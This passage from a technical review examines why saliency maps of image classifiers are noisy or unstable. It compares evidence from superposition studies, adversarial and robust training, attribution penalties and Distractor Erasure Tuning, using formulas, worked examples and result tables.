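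The retrained Inception v1 is good evidence that an image classifier doesn't need arbitrary mixtures. It is weaker evidence about the networks used in most saliency experiments, such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues' clock and cauliflower channel relied on fairly different inputs for the two classes. This is evidence against a single shared pattern, but with a similarity of 0.47, the classes could still share part of a pattern.

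Even a neuron that detects a single concept can pass gradient to irrelevant pixels. For example, a neuron that detects many kinds of car may combine a detector for round headlights with one for square headlights. In a photograph of a car with round headlights, the saliency map could then also highlight pixels where the square-headlight detector is slightly active. The backward pass depends on the detectors' weights and gates, whether or not a person considers the features related. If Cammarata is right, superposition is a less likely cause of noisy maps, but gradient could still leak between related features.

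### An untested causal link

Nobody appears to have measured both how much units mix features and how noisy the saliency maps are in the same classifier. One could test whether mixing causes the noise by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. The test would switch off selected features and recompute the saliency map, but no published experiment seems to have done this. The claim that mixing causes noisy maps is therefore an inference.

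Some studies come close to this measurement. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppresses individual features and measures the effect on the classifier. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) computes attribution maps for the features themselves. It found that a feature often depends on patches other than those where it is most active. For example, a "roaring face" feature depended on the eyes and nose as well as the open mouth.

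*Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct argument that superposition makes a network's output change too steeply for attribution methods that assume stable gradients. Park and colleagues trained a convolutional network on more than 100,000 images of nerve cells from healthy people and people with Parkinson's disease. Some of the network's channels responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes, two structures in the cell, while the features of a sparse autoencoder separated them.

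A gradient can be large without being unstable. For example, the logits of a linear classifier with huge weights have the same large gradients at every image. To explain unstable saliency maps, superposition would have to make the gradients change quickly from one image to the next, which is a separate claim from making them large.

The autoencoder that Park and colleagues used to interpret features left 72% of the variation in the activations unexplained, although classification accuracy fell only from 90.3% to 88.2%. Pixel maps recomputed through such an autoencoder might look cleaner simply because so much of the signal was missing. A fair test would first compute the map with all the autoencoder's features switched on, then measure only the further change when some are switched off.

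Cammarata's networks offer another possible test, since the original and improved versions of Inception v1 have the same size and training data but differ greatly in how legible their last layers are. If entanglement causes much of the noise, the improved version should have cleaner saliency maps. The architectural changes could also affect the maps in other ways, so the comparison would be most convincing if, across several versions, those with less entanglement also had less noise.

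## Experiments that retrain the network

The specks that filters, pruning and smoothing are meant to remove from a saliency map may be accurate. If a classifier relies on fine patterns that people can't see, a map that shows those patterns correctly will look like noise. A faithful map would then look cleaner only if the network changed, and several research groups have retrained classifiers to see what happens to their maps.

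### Patterns that people overlook

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model in which scattered attribution is correct. The label $y$ is 1 or −1. One strong pixel equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of $d$ weak pixels is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak pixels and $\eta$ is 0.04. The sign of a single weak pixel matches the label only 51.6% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.04 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99.99% of the time. A classifier that uses this average has the same small gradient at every weak pixel and none at the strong one. Its saliency map is faithful, although it leaves out the one pixel a person would choose. The map is also stable.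 Because the classifier is linear, its gradient is the same for every input. If a network really relies on fine patterns, that could therefore explain why its saliency maps are noisy, but it doesn't by itself explain why they are unstable.

An adversary can make almost all of this classifier's predictions wrong by shifting every weak pixel by 0.08 against the label, which moves the average from 0.04 times the label to −0.04 times the label. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered images has at most 19% accuracy against shifts of this size.

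Adversarial training is the usual defence. At each step, it looks for the small perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the training loss $\mathcal{L}$, and then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the perturbed image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big]$$

In the simple model, this leads a linear classifier to rely on the strong pixel. Its accuracy is then 95% with or without an attack, and its map has one bright pixel. Each of the two maps correctly describes the classifier it was computed from.

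Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such patterns in photographs. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label. A useful feature is robust if that correlation survives the worst small perturbation, and non-robust otherwise.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" isolated non-robust features by choosing a new label for each training image and changing the image very slightly so that an ordinary network predicted that label. For example, an image that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". New networks were trained on these apparently mislabelled images and tested on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, including some from Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes such as dogs and birds.

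| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, each class given another class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With random labels, the perturbations might have added a little visible evidence for the new class, and Gabriel Goh found that this accounts for a small part of the accuracy. Such evidence can't easily explain the result in the last row, where the visible features consistently point to the wrong class. The networks must have learned from the tiny perturbations, and what they learned carried over to ordinary photographs.

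This is strong evidence that ordinary training picks up useful patterns that people overlook. People may notice some of them, though. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a study in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images, and did well above chance for most of them. Not every adversarial perturbation uses such patterns. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which networks couldn't learn a good classifier.

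The link between these patterns and the specks in saliency maps comes from a theory that Ilyas and colleagues worked out for normally distributed classes, not from the relabelling experiment. Suppose one pixel has a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The two are equally informative, but the best linear classifier divides each mean by the variance $\sigma^2$, which gives weights of 1 and 10. The pixel with the barely visible variation is therefore ten times as bright in the map.

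Robust training acts as if the variances were larger:

$$\sigma_r^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}+\frac1\lambda+\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}+\frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

Here $\lambda$ decreases as the allowed perturbation grows. For $\lambda=10$, the weights become 0.84 and 0.73. The angle between the gradient and the line joining the two class averages falls from 79 to 35 degrees, so the map looks more like the visible difference between the classes.

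Ilyas and colleagues conclude that methods that make an ordinary network's saliency map cleaner hide features the network uses. In their view, a map can be both faithful and easy to read only if training discourages the network from using non-robust features.

### Cleaner gradients from robust networks

Tsipras and colleagues compared gradients from ordinary and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. Gradients from the ordinary networks looked noisy, while those from the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features. They judged this by looking at pictures of the gradients, and described the experiments as exploratory.

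To measure stability, Bansal and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of their 1,735 photographs and compared the gradients before and after. The average rank correlation was about 36 times as high for the robust networks as for the ordinary ones. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the ordinary networks' average must have been below about 0.03. The noise may have changed some of the ordinary networks' predictions, which would make the comparison less fair.

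Bansal and colleagues used the plain gradient for both kinds of network, so the difference must come from the networks. This is good evidence that much of the instability comes from the function an ordinary network computes. But robust training lowered ImageNet accuracy from 75.6% to 56.3% for ResNet-50 and from 68.9% to 50.9% for GoogLeNet.

### Three explanations for the cleaner maps

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, propose that the gradient of a robust network resembles the image. They define the alignment between an image $x$ and the gradient of its class score as

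$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|x^T\nabla S(x)|}{\|\nabla S(x)\|}$$

For a linear classifier with two classes and no bias, this equals the distance from the image to the nearest point where the prediction changes. For the image (3, 4), the distance is 3 if the gradient points along (1, 0), and 5, the largest possible, if it points along (3, 4). The gradient of the classifier that is hardest to fool at this image is therefore a scaled copy of the image.

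To test this on deep networks, Etmann and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 with a penalty on the squared gradient of the loss, which also makes networks more robust. Increasing the penalty raised both the median alignment and the median robustness. But within a single ImageNet network, they saw no correlation between an image's alignment and its robustness. The product $x^T\nabla S$ was also negative about as often as positive, so the gradient resembled a negative of the image about as often as the image itself. On handwritten digits, the correlation within a network was strong, probably because those networks are closer to linear.

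The alignment theory thus describes an average trend in ImageNet networks but doesn't predict which maps will be clean. Resemblance to the image is also a doubtful sign of a map's quality, since Guided Backpropagation maps resemble the image even when the network has random weights. A robust network's gradient also resembles the image, but it does describe the network's class score.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, start from the idea that natural images fill only a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. A tiny step along the manifold leads to another plausible image, and a step off it leads to something like static. They measure how much of the gradient points off the manifold:

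$$\frac{\|\nabla f-P\nabla f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

$P$ keeps only the part of the gradient along the manifold. For very small random noise, the fraction of the gradient that $P$ removes provably equals the share of the network's response that comes from the off-manifold part of the noise. A network that ignores off-manifold noise therefore has a gradient that looks like a change between plausible images.

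For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value in natural images. The gradient (6, −4) of the two-pixel contrast network splits into (1, 1) along the manifold and (5, −5) off it, so 96% of its squared length lies off the manifold. The contrast is always zero on natural images, so reducing the network's sensitivity to it would not lower the ordinary training loss. Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but the network needs some slopes along the manifold to tell natural images apart. The off-manifold slopes can shrink without changing its output on those images.

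Srinivas and colleagues made networks robust through gradient penalties, training with noise and adversarial training, and confirmed that these networks respond less to off-manifold noise. They scored the networks' gradients by their similarity to the gradients of generative models, which learn what natural images look like. This score correlated well with off-manifold robustness, but it measures appearance, and a gradient could look natural without being stable.

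They also separate the image into a signal and a distractor, which they define as the part that is independent of the label. They state that the gradient of the best possible classifier lies entirely on the signal, but this isn't true in general. In the lighting example, the wall is independent of the class, but the best classifier gives it a weight of −1 to cancel the lighting. The result needs a further condition, such as the signal and the distractor sharing no noise.

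In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) explain why the saliency maps of robust networks often have only a few bright pixels. Adversarial training usually lets every pixel change by up to $\epsilon$. These changes can shift a linear classifier's score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of its absolute weights, so training penalizes a large sum.

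Suppose a signal $s$ appears in two pixels, as $x_1=2s$ and $x_2=s$. The weights (0.5, 0) and (0.4, 0.2) both recover $s$, but their absolute sums are 0.5 and 0.6, so this kind of training produces the first pair. The map then highlights only $x_1$, even though $x_2$ also contains the signal. If the attack instead limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, the second pair is better, because its weight vector is shorter (0.45 compared with 0.5).

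Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and a method closely related to adversarial training, as the amount of data and number of units grow to infinity and the attack size shrinks to zero. Their experiments with ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet agree with the theory. Stronger attacks during training gave sparser gradients, but attacks limited by overall length didn't increase Hoyer sparsity, a standard measure of sparsity. A sparse map is less noisy by definition, but they didn't test whether it is also more stable.

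### Adding smoothing inside the network

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, a study from March 2026, measured both. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra smoothing block. The block blurs each channel $A$ in an early layer with a Gaussian filter $G$, mixes the blurred channels with learned weights $W$, and adds the result to the original:

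$$A+W\,G(A)$$

The original channels still pass through, so the network can keep fine detail if it needs it.

For each dataset, the table gives their results for the plain gradient on 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly. Sparsity is the Gini index, which is 0 when attribution is spread evenly and close to 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of it. Output instability is measured by a metric called relative output stability, which divides the change in the map by the change in the class scores, so lower values are better. The faithfulness score is higher when removing the highest-ranked pixels reduces accuracy more.

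| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Sparsity | Output instability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Clothing | Adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Clothing | Adversarial + smoothing | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial + smoothing | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
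| Imagenette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette | Adversarial + smoothing | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made the maps sparser, though only slightly on Imagenette. It also made the maps more stable when noise was added to the image, as measured by SSIM in cases where the prediction stayed the same. Smoothing improved this stability further, most clearly on Imagenette.

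Adversarial training increased output instability on all three datasets. Smoothing reversed about two thirds of the increase for the clothing dataset and more than three quarters for Imagenette, but almost none for CIFAR-10. The smoothed networks were still slightly worse on this measure than the ordinary ones. The abstract's claim that smoothing improves both kinds of stability is therefore true only in comparison with adversarial training alone.

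The stability scores could have worsened even if the maps became steadier, because they divide the change in the map by the change in the class scores. If noise changes an ordinary network's map by 10% and its class scores by 0.1, the ratio is 1. If the same noise changes a robust network's map by 5% and its class scores by 0.025, the ratio is 2, although the map changed half as much. Adversarial training is meant to keep the class scores steady, so it can worsen the ratio by shrinking the denominator. This would also explain how the two kinds of stability could move in opposite directions.

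The type of filter also mattered. On Imagenette, replacing the Gaussian filter with one that takes the local mean lowered output instability to 2.52, better than with ordinary training. But for Integrated Gradients on the clothing images, the mean filter raised the score to 10.18, compared with 9.19 for adversarial training without smoothing. Bhusal and colleagues didn't include a network with smoothing but no adversarial training in their main comparison, so that comparison doesn't show what smoothing does alone.

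Adversarial training caused most of the loss in accuracy. Smoothing made little difference on two datasets but lowered accuracy by another 4 points on Imagenette, where the network misclassified a third of the images.

In a user study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated plain gradient maps on a scale of 1 to 5 for 20 clothing and CIFAR-10 images. The average rating for whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. When participants saw all three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map easiest to understand.

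These ratings measure how the maps look, because participants could not know what each network had used. Participants also rated their trust in the classification, which averaged 2.02 for ordinary training and 3.14 with smoothing. The cleaner maps apparently raised trust even though the smoothed networks make about twice as many mistakes on these datasets.

### Penalties on the map itself

Training can also target the attribution map directly. In an early version by Ross and colleagues, a person marks the irrelevant pixels in each training image, and training penalises any gradient there. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoid the need for marked pixels by penalising differences between neighbouring attributions:

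$$\text{loss}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\Big(|\phi_{i+1,j}-\phi_{i,j}|+|\phi_{i,j+1}-\phi_{i,j}|\Big)$$

The attributions $\phi$ come from expected gradients, a form of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines drawn from the training images instead of using one black image. Each training step needs only one randomly chosen baseline per image, which keeps the amount of computation low.

On CIFAR-10, the maps became visibly smoother and often followed the object more closely. Accuracy fell from 93% to 85%, but on images with strong noise the retrained network was more than twice as accurate as the original. The predictions therefore became more robust, but Erion and colleagues didn't measure how much the maps themselves changed under noise.

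A penalty of this kind can make a map tidy without making the classifier easier to understand. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, repeated an earlier attack that adds a training penalty to push every gradient map towards an arbitrary block of pixels in the top left corner. The networks were as accurate as before, but their gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps were uninformative. The gradient maps correctly give the slopes at each image, but they show almost nothing about how the network tells the classes apart.

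### Distractor Erasure Tuning

Bhalla and colleagues developed the method that most directly tests the idea of removing distracting features by retraining. They divide an image into a signal and a distractor. The signal is the smallest part of the image that alone predicts the label as well as the whole image does and leaves no information about the label in the rest, which is the distractor.

This distractor differs from suppressors and contextual distractors, which can both belong to the signal. In the lighting example, both pixels together predict the class better than the object's pixel alone, so the wall belongs to the signal. A region that lowers one class score can also belong to the signal, if it is evidence for another class.

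An ordinary network may react to the erasure of a distractor simply because it has never seen an image with a blank area. Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET) trains the network not to react. For an image $x$ and a mask $m$ that is 1 where the image stays visible and 0 elsewhere, the erased image is

$$x_s=m\odot x+(1-m)\odot q$$

where $q$ is a uniform colour drawn at random from around the dataset's average. DiET starts with a copy $f_v$ of the original network $f_b$ and a mask that keeps everything, and then repeats three steps:

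1. With the network fixed, it adjusts each image's mask to keep as little as possible while changing the output as little as possible, by minimising $\|m\|_1+\lambda_1\|f_v(x)-f_v(x_s)\|_1$.
2. It rounds the mask to zeros and ones, and erases a larger share of the image in each round.
3. With the masks fixed, it trains the network to give the same output for the full and erased images while staying close to the original network, by minimising $\|f_v(x)-f_v(x_s)\|_1+\lambda_2\|f_b(x)-f_v(x)\|_1$.

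In the earlier example, the background pixel $x_2$ is 0.3 in every training image. If the classifier is now $S=x_1+0.5(x_2-0.3)$, erasing $x_2$ by setting it to 0.5 raises the score by 0.1. The third step can remove this effect by changing the weight on $x_2$ from 0.5 to 0, which leaves every training score unchanged but removes the gradient at $x_2$.

Bhalla and colleagues tested DiET with ResNet-18 networks on images where the features that determine the label are known. In Hard MNIST, the signal is a large digit on a coloured background with smaller digits and patches of noise. In the chest X-ray set, they added a barely visible patch of noise to every healthy image. Moving the patches to the pneumonia images cut the network's accuracy from 100% to 0%, which shows that it relied completely on the patch.

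The table shows the Jaccard overlap between each method's highest-ranked pixels and the signal, where 1 is a perfect match. FullGrad adds contributions from the network's biases to the gradient.

| Method | Hard MNIST | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.821 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.528 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.045 |
| Plain gradient | 0.117 | 0.017 |

The X-ray result is impressive because the network certainly relied on the patch and the plain gradient almost entirely missed it. However, DiET's map is the learned mask, not a gradient, and it is coarser than the image, which makes it look cleaner and helps it cover a compact patch. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of retraining from that of using a mask. Plain gradient maps of the same network before and after tuning would show whether retraining itself reduces the noise.

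The tuned networks gave the same prediction as the originals for at least 99.5% of images in all three datasets, the third of which contains celebrity portraits. But networks can agree on predictions and still have different gradients, as the two-pixel classifier shows. Bhalla and colleagues provide some better evidence that the masks describe the original networks. When they hid the lowest-ranked pixels from those networks, DiET's rankings generally preserved accuracy better than gradient-based rankings did.

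DiET also worked when Bhalla and colleagues started from the networks with manipulated gradients, so it was robust to this change in the network. They didn't test whether the masks stay the same when the image changes slightly.

### A clean map of a different network

A clean map after retraining doesn't show that the old map was wrong. The plain gradient is exact for both networks, but retraining changes the function the network computes. A user who wants to know why the original classifier made a decision therefore can't simply replace its noisy map with one from the robust network. SmoothGrad can mislead in a similar way, by making an ordinary network's map resemble a robust network's.

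If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the specks in the original network's saliency maps showed patterns that helped it classify photographs, and retraining made it stop using them. In the account of Srinivas and colleagues, many of the specks showed gradients that hardly matter for natural images because they point off the manifold of those images, which would mean that retraining removed a sensitivity the network never needed.

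In the study by Bhusal and colleagues, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about 10 percentage points, which fits the first account. But Lunk and colleagues found that training against very weak attacks made gradients sparser with accuracy comparable to ordinary training, which fits the second. Both accounts may be partly right. Accuracy isn't decisive evidence for either, since adversarial training could lower it for other reasons, and a network could replace one useful pattern with another without losing accuracy.

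The studies also measured different properties of the maps, and only two of them tested stability under small changes to the image.

| Study | Change in training | What it measured in the maps | Stability to image changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | Adversarial | Appearance, by eye | No |
| Etmann and colleagues | Gradient penalty | Resemblance to the image | No |
| Srinivas and colleagues | Several robust methods | Resemblance to generative models' gradients | No |
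| Lunk and colleagues | Adversarial | Sparsity | No |
| Erion and colleagues | Smoothness penalty | Smoothness | No |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Distractor erasure | Localisation, effect of hiding pixels | No |
| Bansal and colleagues | Adversarial | Similarity before and after noise | Yes |
| Bhusal and colleagues | Adversarial, with and without smoothing | Sparsity, faithfulness, user ratings | Yes |

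Both studies that tested stability used adversarial training, which reduces sensitivity to small changes across the whole image. This may make a network less dependent on distracting features, but it also changes the slopes on the object itself, so the gains in stability can't be credited to removing distracting features. DiET targets distractors much more specifically, but Bhalla and colleagues tested it only for localisation and the effect of hiding pixels.
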